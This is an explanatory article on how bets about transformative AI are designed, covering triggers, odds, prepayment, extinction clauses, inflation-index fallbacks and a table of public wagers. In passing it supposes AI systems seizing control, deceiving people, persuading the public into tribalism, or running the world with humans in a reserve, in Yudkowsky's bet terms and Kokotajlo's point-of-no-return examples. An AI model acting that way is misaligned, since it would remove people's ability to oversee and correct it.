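# Designing bets on transformative AI: stakes, timing and payment

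## What a bet on transformative AI is and what it is for

A bet on transformative AI is an agreement between people who disagree about whether, or how soon, artificial intelligence will change the world on a very large scale. They specify an event, a date and two sums of money, and the side that turns out to be wrong loses money. Economists, philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have made at least a dozen of these bets in public since 2017. Most were for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. The two sides of the largest bet, made in August 2026, put up a total of $300,000.

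People disagree widely about the effects of AI, and argument has done little to resolve their disagreements. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who says AI could raise economic growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes of 30 per cent or more. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a baseline. The gap is even wider on human extinction. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) guessed that the yearly risk was one in ten million. Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) within five years, and put the chance of doom at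 about 90 per cent if it came.

### From transformative AI to a trigger

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, who introduced it in 2016 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky also gave a longer definition, under which AI counts if it meets any one of these descriptions:

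- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a change on that scale.
- It could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of world wages, at about the cost of hiring people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a change, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

People tend to take the definition to mean something much milder. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser blames this on talk of a "4th industrial revolution" and points out that, on six measures of human power and well-being, the original Industrial Revolution was a bigger change than the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that AI's effects on business and on state surveillance may be transformative in some sense but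 fall far short of an industrial revolution.

None of this is precise enough to bet on. Karnofsky conceded that even the longer definition "still leaves plenty of room for individual judgment", so two people could see the same events and disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived. Bettors therefore replace it with a trigger, an observable event that decides who wins. LessWrong's *Betting*, a page on a forum about reasoning and AI, calls this step operationalizing a belief. The economist Bryan Caplan has done it several times. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he first describes the disagreement in ordinary language, dismisses that description as "vague poetry", and then gives the actual wording, which makes the outcome depend on whether world output quadruples or halves.

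Other bettors have picked quite different triggers. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, used US unemployment above 8 per cent. The August 2026 bet requires US output per person to rise 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which summarises the terms the parties agreed on X. That is close to what some economists now mean by "transformative". In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15 per cent a year in the "extreme" scenario, the one in which AI has transformative effects.

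A trigger is always a stand-in for transformative AI, though. An ordinary recession could push unemployment past 8 per cent even if AI played no part. Some bets that mention AI have little to do with transformation. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, for example, depends on the revenues of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia.

### Stakes, odds and break-even probability

Suppose Ada thinks some trigger will happen by 2033 and Ben thinks it won't. They agree that Ben will pay Ada $400 if it happens by then and Ada will pay Ben $100 if it doesn't. A side's stake is the amount it pays if it loses, so Ada's stake is $100, Ben's is $400, and the odds are 4 to 1. Each is the other's counterparty. Settlement means deciding who won and paying them.

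Should Ada accept? Call her probability of the trigger *p*. She gains $400 with probability *p* and loses $100 with probability 1 − *p*, so on average she makes

400*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 500*p* − 100 dollars.

This is zero when *p* is 20 per cent, which is therefore her break-even probability. In general, someone who risks L to gain G if the event happens has a break-even probability of L/(L + G). It is easy to swap L and G by mistake. A person who risks $2,000 to win $1,000 needs to be at least two-thirds sure of winning, not one-third.

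Ben breaks even at the same 20 per cent, so the bet suits him if he thinks the trigger is less likely than that. If Ada believes the probability is 30 per cent and Ben believes it is 5 per cent, she expects to gain $50 and he expects to gain $75. They can't both be right, but taking the bet is reasonable for each of them given what they believe.

An onlooker can infer only a bound on a bettor's beliefs from the odds. Ada's acceptance shows that she puts the chance above 20 per cent, but she could put it at 21 or 90. This matters most when the odds are lopsided. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Miles Brundage bets $20,000 against Gary Marcus's $2,000 that AI will manage at least eight of ten hard tasks. Brundage needs to be about 91 per cent confident to expect a profit. Marcus, the sceptic, could accept even if he thought AI would probably succeed, and the terms include a warning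 not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

### Where these bets differ from a bet on an election

The 20 per cent figure assumes that a dollar is worth the same to Ada whatever the outcome, and that Ben will pay if he loses. Both assumptions are close enough to true for an election bet, because the result hardly changes how much the winner needs the money or whether the loser can pay. In a bet on transformative AI, the arrival of transformative AI can itself make either assumption false.

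The marginal utility of money is how much good one more dollar does its owner, and it usually falls as wealth rises. To someone who lives on $20,000 a year, $400 is several weeks of food, but a millionaire would hardly notice it. If AI makes everyone enormously rich, Ada collects her $400 when she has least use for it, and a 20 per cent chance is no longer enough to make the bet worthwhile. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan worried about this in a wager with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. He wrote that if Barnett was right about growth, $2,000 in plain dollars would be "a trivial sum in 2043", so they fixed the stakes as a quantity of shares instead. Barnett had already made a similar bet with Ted Sanders.

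The effect can also run the other way. Someone who loses a job to AI may need the $400 far more than before. State-dependent utility is the general name for cases where a dollar's value to its owner depends on which event happens.

Any private bet carries some risk of default, meaning that the loser fails or refuses to pay. In a bet on transformative AI, the event itself may cause the default, by killing the loser (and the winner) or by wrecking the banks and courts that would move the money. In 2017 Caplan bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to end the world. Their terms cover only an end caused by AI, but Caplan says in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he would have accepted the same odds on an end from any cause, since he couldn't collect in either case.

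The usual way around this is a prepaid bet. Caplan (2026) describes it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*: "The optimist prepays the pessimist." The side that expects no catastrophe hands over money at the start and gets it back with a premium if none comes. Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until settlement, is a more familiar protection. It helps against a loser who doesn't want to pay, but much less if the third party may be gone too.

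Most of these bets also tie up money for years. As with any long-term wager, the return that money could have earned elsewhere is an opportunity cost. Grilo puts the historical return on global stocks at 5 per cent a year after inflation. At that rate $100 grows to about $163 in ten years, so a bettor who locks up $100 for a decade gives up about $63 in today's money, whoever wins the bet.

The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. If savings earn 5 per cent while prices rise 3 per cent, the saver can buy only about 2 per cent more each year. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 in 2017 in return for an inflation-adjusted $200 in 2030, and calculated that the $100 would double over that period at a real rate of 5.5 per cent. Because he dismisses the doomsday scenario, he regards the deal as mainly a bet that real rates will stay below 5.5 per cent.

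### Why people make them

People bet on transformative AI despite these obstacles for roughly three kinds of reasons, and terms that suit one purpose can make the bet useless for another.

Many people bet to test beliefs, their own or someone else's. LessWrong's page gives the standard argument that a person who is offered a bet should either take it or change their mind until it no longer looks profitable. The economist Alex Tabarrok puts it more rudely, calling a bet a tax on bullshit. He repeats the line in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, but adds that neither side of the August 2026 bet seems to him to be bullshitting. LessWrong's page allows some exceptions, including doubt about whether the loser will pay. This exception matters a great deal for bets on AI, because someone who fully believes in extinction may still refuse an ordinary bet on it, knowing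 that nobody would be left to pay.

A bet meant to test a disagreement needs a break-even probability between the two sides' beliefs, which is easy to get wrong. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, by Barnett and Besiroglu, answered a 2022 post that gave a better than 30 per cent chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. Taking their offers made sense only for someone more than 50 per cent sure that AI would pass at least two of seven milestones by 2026, or more than 75 per cent sure that it would by 2030. One commenter objected that a reader could agree with the whole post and still sensibly refuse. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so a believer ought to find them much more likely than 30 per cent. He may be right, but a refusal by itself still proved little about whether someone believed the post.

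Because his money and reputation were at risk, Barnett downloaded one of the test sets he had bet on and found that many of its supposedly hard mathematics problems were routine.

Making more bets doesn't necessarily provide more tests, either, because ten bets that depend on the same question amount to one bet with a larger stake. AI Futures Project's follow-up to its scenario *AI 2027* reports that most of the wagers people offered the group depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028.

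Other people bet to make money. Grilo had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause than reducing extinction risk, and looked for a bet with someone very worried about AI to raise money for animal welfare. For this purpose, it matters whether the counterparty will pay and whether the return beats the stock market, but it hardly matters whether the bet changes anyone's mind.

A bet can also be a hedge, in which case the odds a person accepts may not reflect their beliefs. A translator who gives mass unemployment from AI a 15 per cent chance would lose $25 on average by taking Ada's side of the bet above. She might still be wise to take it, because the $400 would arrive when she had no income, just as people sensibly buy fire insurance at a price that leaves the insurer a profit. An onlooker who read her bet as a forecast would wrongly conclude that she thinks the chance is above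 20 per cent.

Finally, some people bet to show others that they are serious. When commenters told Colbourn that he could have borrowed the money on better terms than Grilo's, he answered that his major motivation was signalling, or "putting my money where my mouth is". Such a bet has to be public, and large enough that losing it would hurt. Colbourn thought his would have been a stronger signal if his opponent had come from outside the group of people who already worry about AI. An offer can show seriousness even if nobody accepts it. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022), for example, challenged Musk in a business magazine.

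Signalling makes bets less useful as evidence of what people believe. One commenter on the Grilo bet complained that people who accept poor financial terms for publicity, but present the bet as a statement of belief, make all bets less informative. Colbourn denied that the terms were poor for him. But he also said he had made an exception on timing to get the bet agreed, and would have been more comfortable with five years, so its end date is a weak guide to when he expected disaster. Marcus and Brundage are more open about their aim, which they say is to contribute to public discussion. Each has promised to donate his stake whoever wins, so only the choice of charity depends on the result.

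### The main bets so far

In each row the side that expects the event comes first, and so does its stake. "Real" means adjusted for inflation.

| Parties | Year | Stakes | Trigger | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky v Caplan | 2017 | Prepaid: Caplan gives $100, gets back $200 real | AI outside human control ends the world | 1 January 2030 |
| Tomás B. v Barnett and Besiroglu | 2022 | $500 v $500 | At least two of seven AI milestones | 1 January 2026 |
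| Nathan Helm-Burger v Barnett and Besiroglu | 2022 | $1,500 v $500 | The same milestones | 1 January 2030 |
| Barnett v Sanders | 2023 | $1,000 v $4,000, held as index-fund value | World output or energy use 30% above its previous peak | 1 January 2043 |
| Barnett v Caplan | 2023 | $500 v $2,000, held as stock-index value | World output 30% above its previous peak | 1 January 2043 |
| Colbourn v Grilo | 2024 | Prepaid: Grilo gives €10,000, gets back €20,000 real | Human extinction | End of 2027 |
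| Brundage v Marcus, in Marcus and Brundage | 2024 | $20,000 v $2,000, to charity | AI can do 8 of 10 tasks | End of 2027 |
| Karnofsky v Caplan | Mid-2020s | $1,000 v $5,000, real | World output at least four times, or at most half, its 2024 level | End of 2044 |
| Manheim v Grilo | 2025 | $1,000 v $2,000, to charity | Average US unemployment above 8% in 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Colbourn v Caplan | 2026 | Prepaid: Caplan gives $250, gets back $500 real | The end of the world, on Yudkowsky's terms | 1 January 2030 |
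| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen v Moll and Ho, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | 2026 | $60,000 v $240,000, real | US real output per person 15% above its previous peak within a year | End of 2033 |

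## Outcomes in which the winner cannot collect or has no use for the money

A bettor on transformative AI can be right and still gain nothing. The loser may be dead or have no means of paying, or may be able to pay only when money is of no use to the winner. No wording in the bet can make a dead loser pay, but the parties can prepare for money becoming useless to the winner by agreeing on another form of payment or an earlier date.

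In the table, the optimist is the side that expects no catastrophe and the pessimist is the side that does.

| Outcome | Who has a claim | Can the loser pay? | Clause that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | The pessimist | No | None, except payment in advance |
| People survive, but courts, banks or the currency don't | Usually the optimist | Hardly ever, at least for a while | Postponement, or a population below which the debt lapses |
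| People live but don't control the economy | Usually the optimist | Perhaps not, if people own very little | An earlier trigger; loss of control is hard to judge |
| Great abundance | The side that expected rapid change | Yes, but the money hardly matters | A stake that grows with the economy |
| The money comes too late for the winner's purpose | The side that expected rapid change | Yes, but pointlessly | An earlier trigger, or payment in advance |
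| A bettor or judge is dead or incapacitated | The winner or the winner's heirs | Yes, if the debt binds the estate | Heirs, a named payee, a substitute judge |
| Official figures are missing or no longer mean much | Unclear until the parties have a substitute | Yes | A fallback index and a named person to choose it |

### Extinction and collapse

In 2012 a customer of the bookmaker Sportsbet bet $150 on the end of the world at odds of $501, for a return of $75,150. Scoop's *Punter Bets $150 That the World Will End* quotes the firm's Shaun Anderson, who admitted that "it may be difficult for us to pay out" but promised to try if one member of staff was left. Heirs, judges and index clauses do not solve this problem. The pessimist must receive the money beforehand, which is why Caplan and Grilo both paid first.

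Rules about the cause of an extinction also can matter only if somebody survives. Caplan (2017) gives the full terms of his bet with Yudkowsky, under which Caplan wins even if the world ends, provided that somebody who controls an AGI uses it to end the world on purpose, in the way they intended. (Somebody who just builds an AGI and releases it doesn't count.) Yudkowsky would then owe Caplan $200, but both would be dead.

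If people survive a disaster that destroys the banks and courts, the optimist has won under most definitions, because humanity isn't extinct. But the optimist has nowhere to sue and perhaps no currency worth having. The bettors could agree in advance to cancel the debt if the population falls below some level, or to postpone it until ordinary payments resume. Postponing it preserves the optimist's claim without requiring the pessimist to pay when payment is impossible. Grilo and Colbourn did neither and fixed January 2028 as the month of payment.

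The economist Robin Hanson has suggested tickets to a survival shelter as a prize that might keep its value in a disaster. Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that this works only if the shelter offers some protection, the holder has time to reach it, and the people at the door still honour tickets. A shelter would probably offer no protection against an AI that can hunt people down.

### Where three agreements draw the line

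The parties need a definition of catastrophe that survivors could apply. Under the terms Yudkowsky wrote for the 2017 bet, the world has not ended if there are still "biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan wins if any humans who have not been uploaded (turned into software) remain there, whatever has happened to humanity's "cosmic resource endowment", which is roughly everything that people and their descendants could one day have made of the universe's resources. Yudkowsky wins only if no such humans remain and an AGI outside human control is diverting most of that endowment to things of little humane value. He notes that the fate of the endowment is what he actually cares about, and it guides the judge in doubtful cases.

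Under the terms of the bet, the world has not ended if everyone still seems to be here and nobody definitely knows of anything like an AGI. This holds even if someone argues that we live in a simulation or that an AGI is deceiving us.

Grilo and Colbourn used a much more personal test, under which Colbourn has to pay if he "or any of his heirs" can be found alive at the end of 2027. Despite the title of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, this condition does not depend on AI, so Colbourn would also owe nothing if an asteroid killed him and all his heirs.

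In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, the forum user bruce (2025) describes a third arrangement with Colbourn, which bruce prefers to call a gift. Bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, on condition of "the world population of biological humans being above 1 billion people" at each date. Splitting the payment lets the optimist collect the first part even if a collapse comes between the two dates.

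These definitions give the same result for an ordinary future and for total extinction, but different results for outcomes in between. The next table shows whether the pessimist has to pay, starting from a world population of about 8 billion.

| What happens | 2017 terms (Yudkowsky, later Colbourn, to Caplan) | Colbourn to Grilo | Colbourn to bruce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent of people die, leaving about 2.4 billion | Yes | Yes, if he or an heir survives | Yes |
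| 90 per cent die, leaving about 800 million | Yes | Yes, if he or an heir survives | No |
| A few thousand people survive, all underground, after an AGI seizes the Earth and the resources beyond it | No | Only if he or an heir is among them | No |
| A few thousand people survive, all underground, after a nuclear war without AGI | Yes | Only if he or an heir is among them | No |
| Everybody lives, but AI systems run the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |

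The two underground cases depend on the word "surface". The word makes the 2017 test vivid, but it also means that Yudkowsky could win while thousands of people were alive in bunkers. A drafter who means "any living human" should write that, and specify whether people in bunkers, people on space stations and uploads count.

If a disaster killed 70 per cent of the world's population, more than five billion people, the pessimist would owe money under all three agreements days or months later. Many people would say that the pessimist had been right. A commenter on the gift deed offered to raise the threshold to 5 billion, which would reverse the result, but doubted that it would matter, since a disaster that reduced the population to 5 billion would probably reduce it to 1 billion too. That is a guess, and a pandemic could easily stop in between. The threshold matters little for a better reason: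 an optimist who insists on the lower one gains only a claim on Colbourn that would be hopeless to collect, and so gives up almost nothing by accepting the higher one. The threshold mainly determines who can claim afterwards to have been right, and for that purpose 5 billion seems fairer.

A population threshold would be easier to check after a catastrophe than a subtler test. Even without a census, survivors could probably tell a population of 1 billion from one of 8 billion.

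### Alive but not in charge, or too rich to care

The last row of that table is awkward for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's fears. If an AI took over everything but left humans alive in a reserve, Yudkowsky would regard almost everything he values as lost, yet he would still owe Caplan $200. His ability to pay would depend on whether people in the reserve still owned anything.

A clause about loss of control would settle who wins, but someone would have to judge whether control had been lost, and no statistical office measures that. Hanson and Joshua Fox came closest to a measurable version in 2013. They bet on which kind of AGI would dominate first, software derived from human brains (Hanson's view) or something else (Fox's). They defined dominance as the point when non-biological intelligence of at least human level first directly controls more computing power than ordinary humans do. The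 loser will then owe the value at that time of $3,000 invested in a broad US share fund in 2013.

The bet can't settle until machines have overtaken people, so Fox and Hanson had to allow for a very strange world. Fox lists extinction, extreme utopia, extreme dystopia, and bettors whose minds have been copied thousands of times or merged with others. The bet is void if its terms make little sense by then, for example if nobody can tell which devices control which, though Fox and Hanson intend to tolerate modest ambiguity. This rule spares a judge from having to apply meaningless terms, but it lets the loser argue that the bet is void, and it may cancel the bet in the futures that made it interesting.

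Extinction and a world of unlimited plenty pose different problems for someone drafting a bet. *Loans are bets on doom* treats them as economically much the same because money is useless in both, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether to borrow. But in a world of plenty, the loser is alive, solvent and probably happy to pay, and the only problem is that a fixed sum of dollars is worth little to the winner. A stake in shares, like the one Hanson and Fox chose, solves part of this problem because it grows with the companies, but it doesn't help a winner who can already have everything they want. Money might well keep some use, though, because even a very rich world would have a limited number of original paintings and houses on a particular beach.

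### Money that comes too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, described a failure that can happen even if the banks stay open and the loser pays in full. He argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before world output first doubles within a four-year period or anyone deploys a superhuman AGI.

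He gives three examples:

- A developer has a superhuman AI agent that is still locked up. Nobody knows how to align it (give it goals that people would want it to have), and rivals will soon release their own.
- Weaker AIs have spread through the economy, and they make so much money that nobody can win the political argument for slowing down.
- AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects will never take the risk seriously.

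A cheque would clear in all of them.

In 2020 Kokotajlo thought there was about a 50 per cent chance of reaching the point of no return by 2030. Money was valuable to him only before then, so a bet that paid out afterwards was worth approximately nothing to him, however good the odds. He had already made a deal in which he took the money in advance, but he thought this strictly worse than a low-interest loan, because for $100 today he might have to give a bettor $1,000 in 2035, and a lender perhaps $130. Small sums wouldn't have helped his research either, because he needed knowledge and capable people working on the right things.

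The argument still applies in a milder form, when the winner might be paid in time. Ada, in the earlier example, stood to win $400 or lose $100. Suppose she wants the money for safety research and thinks that, if she wins, she has only a one in four chance of being paid before the point of no return. Her $400 is then worth $100 to her on average, so she needs to be at least 50 per cent sure of the trigger, rather than 20 per cent, to take the bet.

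Kokotajlo asked for suggestions, and one was to bet on a change in market odds, so that he could take his profit when other people came to share his view rather than when the event happened. He liked the idea but noted that where a suitable market exists, he could simply trade in it. The bet also pays only if other people change their minds in time, and in his third example they never do.

Another reply was that Kokotajlo's real problem was leverage, the ability to raise far more money than he owned. Lenders rarely give a private person much more than their collateral is worth, so someone with a big plan needs a funder who believes in it. This weakens the comparison with a cheap loan, which beats a bet only for someone who can get one. Colbourn, for example, told commenters that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income.

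Kokotajlo himself suggested trading effort instead of money. People who expected AI later than he did would act for five years as if he were right, and after that he would act as if they were. The trade would at least have given him effort, which he was short of, though it is hard to see how either side could check whether the other was keeping the bargain.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that influence over the future is lost on a single date. Kokotajlo concedes that the loss might be spread over several years and may already have begun. One critic objected that he treats this gradual loss as an afterthought, when it is what really happens and the single date is only an approximation. If the critic is right, money loses its value to a safety campaigner gradually, and a late payment is still worth something. The argument also depends on what the winner wants. Someone who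 would spend the money on holidays can enjoy it until daily life breaks down, even if work on AI risk has already become hopeless.

Colbourn started from much the same premise but decided to bet. He thought a given sum would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much in 2028, so he took Grilo's money early. The point of no return rules out only a late payment, and it may be a strong argument for betting if the bettor can get the cash soon enough.

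### Death, incapacity and forgetting

Ordinary death is much more likely to spoil a bet than any of these. One reader told Fox that a personal bet on extinction before 2040 amounts to a bet that either humanity or the bettor will be dead by then. If Colbourn had a 0.2 per cent chance of dying in any given year, that risk alone would be 20,000 times Grilo's one-in-ten-million estimate for extinction. If the debt had depended on Colbourn being alive, Grilo would, by his own estimate, have been betting on Colbourn's health. The words "or any of his heirs" remove nearly all of this risk.

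The winner can die too. If Grilo can't choose where the money should go, Colbourn must send it to the organisation Grilo last named, which in 2024 was the animal charity The Humane League. The clause applies whatever the reason Grilo can't choose, so it would cover a coma, when Grilo would not yet have heirs. Yudkowsky's terms pass both sides of the bet to heirs. Whoever has the most credible claim to be Caplan's heir can collect, and Yudkowsky's main heir must pay if he or she has inherited more than $200 from him.

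The alternative is to cancel the bet if a bettor dies, but cancellation clauses can release the loser from paying, as one small wager shows. Chris Koresko agreed to pay an Econlib blogger $25 in October 2021 if no nuclear attack had killed ten or more people by then, and the blogger agreed to pay him $100 if one had. The bet would be cancelled if either man died or became incapacitated, or if neither remembered it within two weeks of the due date. According to Econlib's *I Win a Bet That I Had Forgotten* (2024), Koresko eventually got in touch, thinking that he owed a bottle of wine. The blogger gave him an address for the cheque, and only noticed while writing the post that Koresko owed nothing because neither of them had remembered the bet in time.

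Ted Sanders, who later bet against Barnett, commented in 2017 that the main uncertainty in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky was whether both men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle. He was probably right, since the debt was only $200 and due in thirteen years. For a bet like this, putting the settlement date in both sides' calendars and keeping a copy of the bet with their wills would help more than adding another paragraph about AGI to the terms.

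A bet also needs a way to replace its judge. Yudkowsky's terms call for a "mutually agreeable third party", so the bet does not depend on one person staying alive and competent until 2030. But two people already in a dispute may not agree on a judge. It is safer to name a judge and a substitute at the start, along with someone who will appoint another if neither can serve.

### When the official figures fail

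Many of these bets rely on government statistics, either for the trigger or to adjust the stakes for inflation. These statistics can be missing for reasons unrelated to AI. The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics couldn't collect October prices for the consumer price index (CPI). The bureau's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains that its tables show a dash for that month. The bureau decided not to gather the prices afterwards, partly because people might not remember them accurately.

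The US government itself owes money that depends on the index, through its inflation-protected bonds, and the rules for these are a useful model. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) covers a late figure with a formula:

missing index = last index × (last index ÷ index twelve months before it)^(1/12).

If prices rose 3 per cent over the last twelve months with data, the Treasury's formula adds about 0.25 per cent for the missing month. The Treasury keeps that number even if the real one is published later. If the agency discontinues the index, or changes it in a way that seriously harms investors, the Treasury consults the statisticians and chooses another, and its decision is final. A private bettor should copy all of these rules except the last, which gives the debtor the final say.

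The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* gives a substitute index figure of 325.604 for October 2025. The Dallas Express reported that inflation swaps, which are private contracts on the same index, would use 325.174 under their own rules. The gap is 0.13 per cent, or 26 cents on Yudkowsky's $200. On a $240,000 stake it would be about $317, which could cause a dispute if the parties had not chosen a method. Grilo and Colbourn tie their payment to the index for December 2027 and name no substitute.

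A missing month can also affect the trigger. The same shutdown cancelled the October unemployment report. If that happened in 2027, Manheim and Grilo would have only eleven monthly figures for the year's average. They could average those eleven, as the statisticians did with prices for 2025, but it would be better to agree on that before anyone knew which side it favoured.

It is harder to write a rule for statistics that are still published but that one side no longer believes. On 1 August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and called its jobs numbers rigged. *The Value of Reliable Statistics* (Bloom, Groshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that measures of uncertainty about economic policy then rose sharply. Yudkowsky had provided for something like this in January 2017. His terms allow another index if the CPI is retired or modified, or has "gone totally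 bogus under the Trump administration". That leaves open who decides what is bogus, and the answer is again a third party acceptable to both men. More usefully, Yudkowsky stated the clause's purpose, which is that Caplan should get back twice what he paid "without anything making that amount ludicrously small or large". A judge could still apply that standard if AI had made half the goods in the index free.

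### Who can ever collect

Better drafting can't make the two sides equal. A bet on extinction wins only if no people or bank accounts are left, so only the person who bet on survival can collect at the end date. One commenter told Colbourn, who had bet on extinction against Grilo, that he had agreed to a sure loss, since he would end up either paying or dead. Having the money early is still a real benefit, and Colbourn hoped that PauseAI would use it to make the disaster less likely.

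*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* points out that in betting markets on existential risks (risks of extinction or something comparably final), people who overestimate the risk and bet accordingly lose money gradually, while people who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and perhaps not even then. A list of settled extinction bets will therefore show the optimists winning every time, whether the risk was one in a million or one in two, because nobody would be left to read the list after an extinction. Caplan will deserve his $200 if he collects it in 2030, but his win will be very weak evidence that Yudkowsky's fears were unreasonable.

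*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* suggests a market in near misses instead, such as rates of nuclear or biotech accidents, because these happen repeatedly and people survive to settle the bets. Traders would lose money for underestimating the accident rate as well as for overestimating it, but someone who predicts accidents well could still be badly wrong about how often one ends in extinction.

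A reader of Caplan's 2017 post had already made a different kind of bet. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if somebody creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, the reader's side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of both happening above 1 per cent. The payment again falls due only if people are still alive. But the reader can't win just because superintelligence never arrives, so a win would be direct evidence against the belief that such an AI would destroy the world.

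## Choosing an event that settles while money is still useful

An early trigger leaves the winner time to collect and spend the money, but it may show little about whether AI is transforming the world. A late trigger can come so close to transformation itself that the winner may never see the money. Matthew Barnett's forecasts illustrate how far apart such triggers can be. After losing the bet described below, he said his median date for AGI (the date by which he thought it as likely as not to arrive) was about 2025 if AGI meant AI that does very well in college exams, and 2047 if it meant AI that radically transforms the human condition. He also wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that AI could probably be highly competent, general and dangerous well before it could push growth in world output above 30 per cent a year.

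In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2034. Companies would then need time to adopt it. He gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of AGI, and a 50 per cent chance within ten. He gives the same odds for the time from AGI to the point of no return, when people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Someone with these views who bets on mass job losses has no good reason to expect the money before the point of no return. A bet on AGI itself would usually pay some years earlier, but it wouldn't settle whether AGI changes the economy.

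### Capability milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu bet on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do in tests and demonstrations. In April 2022 they listed seven milestones and offered to bet that no more than one would happen, either by the start of 2026 at even odds or by the start of 2030 at 3 to 1 in their favour. They were also willing to settle in stages, through repeated two-year contracts. Two people accepted. One of them, Nathan Helm-Burger, explained that he was betting only on "frightening progress" towards a transformed world by 2030, not on the transformation itself, so he didn't worry much about whether he could use his winnings.

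Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December. When Barnett conceded, nobody had shown that AI had reached two of the milestones. OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, averaged 86.4 per cent on the first milestone's test, but he doubted it had passed 80 per cent in every subject. He expected to lose anyway, thought a win would probably rest on a technicality, and didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early. Both men paid. One of the winners planned to buy equipment for AI safety research, so for him the money came in time. But that depended on the losers' goodwill, because the terms allowed them to wait.

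By then Barnett had gone back over the milestones and decided that he had judged nearly all of them badly.

| Milestone | Barnett's later judgement |
|---|---|
| Over 80 per cent in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | Guessing scores 25 per cent, and the trend pointed above 90 per cent within a few years |
| A training run of more than 10^30 operations, or one that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | The computing power used was doubling every six months, fast enough to reach this easily |
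| Over 90 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80 per cent of the problems need only routine methods |
| Over 80 per cent on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass all the checks |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold may be easier to win than he had been told |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | Probably still right |
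| Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most drivers cover more than that in a lifetime, so the bar was lower than he had meant |

He may have been too hard on himself about MMLU. A commenter pointed out that average people score only about 35 per cent on it.

The rule for counting milestones made the bet riskier than it looked. Suppose each of the seven had a 30 per cent chance of happening. If they were independent, the chance of at least two would be

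1 − 0.7^7 − 7 × 0.3 × 0.7^6 ≈ 67 per cent.

If the milestones all happened together or not at all, the chance would be 30 per cent. AI progress tends to raise many scores at once, so the true figure would lie between the two. But a bettor who thinks each milestone is unlikely can still be more likely than not to lose an even bet.

After losing, Barnett still saw a huge gap between AI that does well on benchmarks and AI that reshapes the economy, so he did not take the loss as proof that AGI was near. One commenter thought he should now accept the claim he had bet against, that AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years of 2022. The bet couldn't settle their disagreement, which was about what high test scores lead to. Barnett had a decent reason for choosing tests, though. People who expect AI to have almost no economic effect until it suddenly takes off could bet on test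 scores but not on growth.

About three years after the offer, another reader noted that AI had passed all the benchmark and mathematics milestones but neither of the two physical ones. Those two also required someone to publish the evidence. The robot's makers would have had to report an error rate below 1 per cent, and Tesla to count the mistakes that a human driver had prevented. AI might become good enough to do the dishes without anyone building and testing the robot.

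In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that Grilo pay him $50,000 at once. Greenblatt would pay back $75,000 if AI could not automate a typical senior software or research engineer by 2031. He was looking for an important capability that AI would reach before it was too late for people to intervene. The test was the engineer's job as it was in 2025, because a job may change until it consists of whatever AI can't do.

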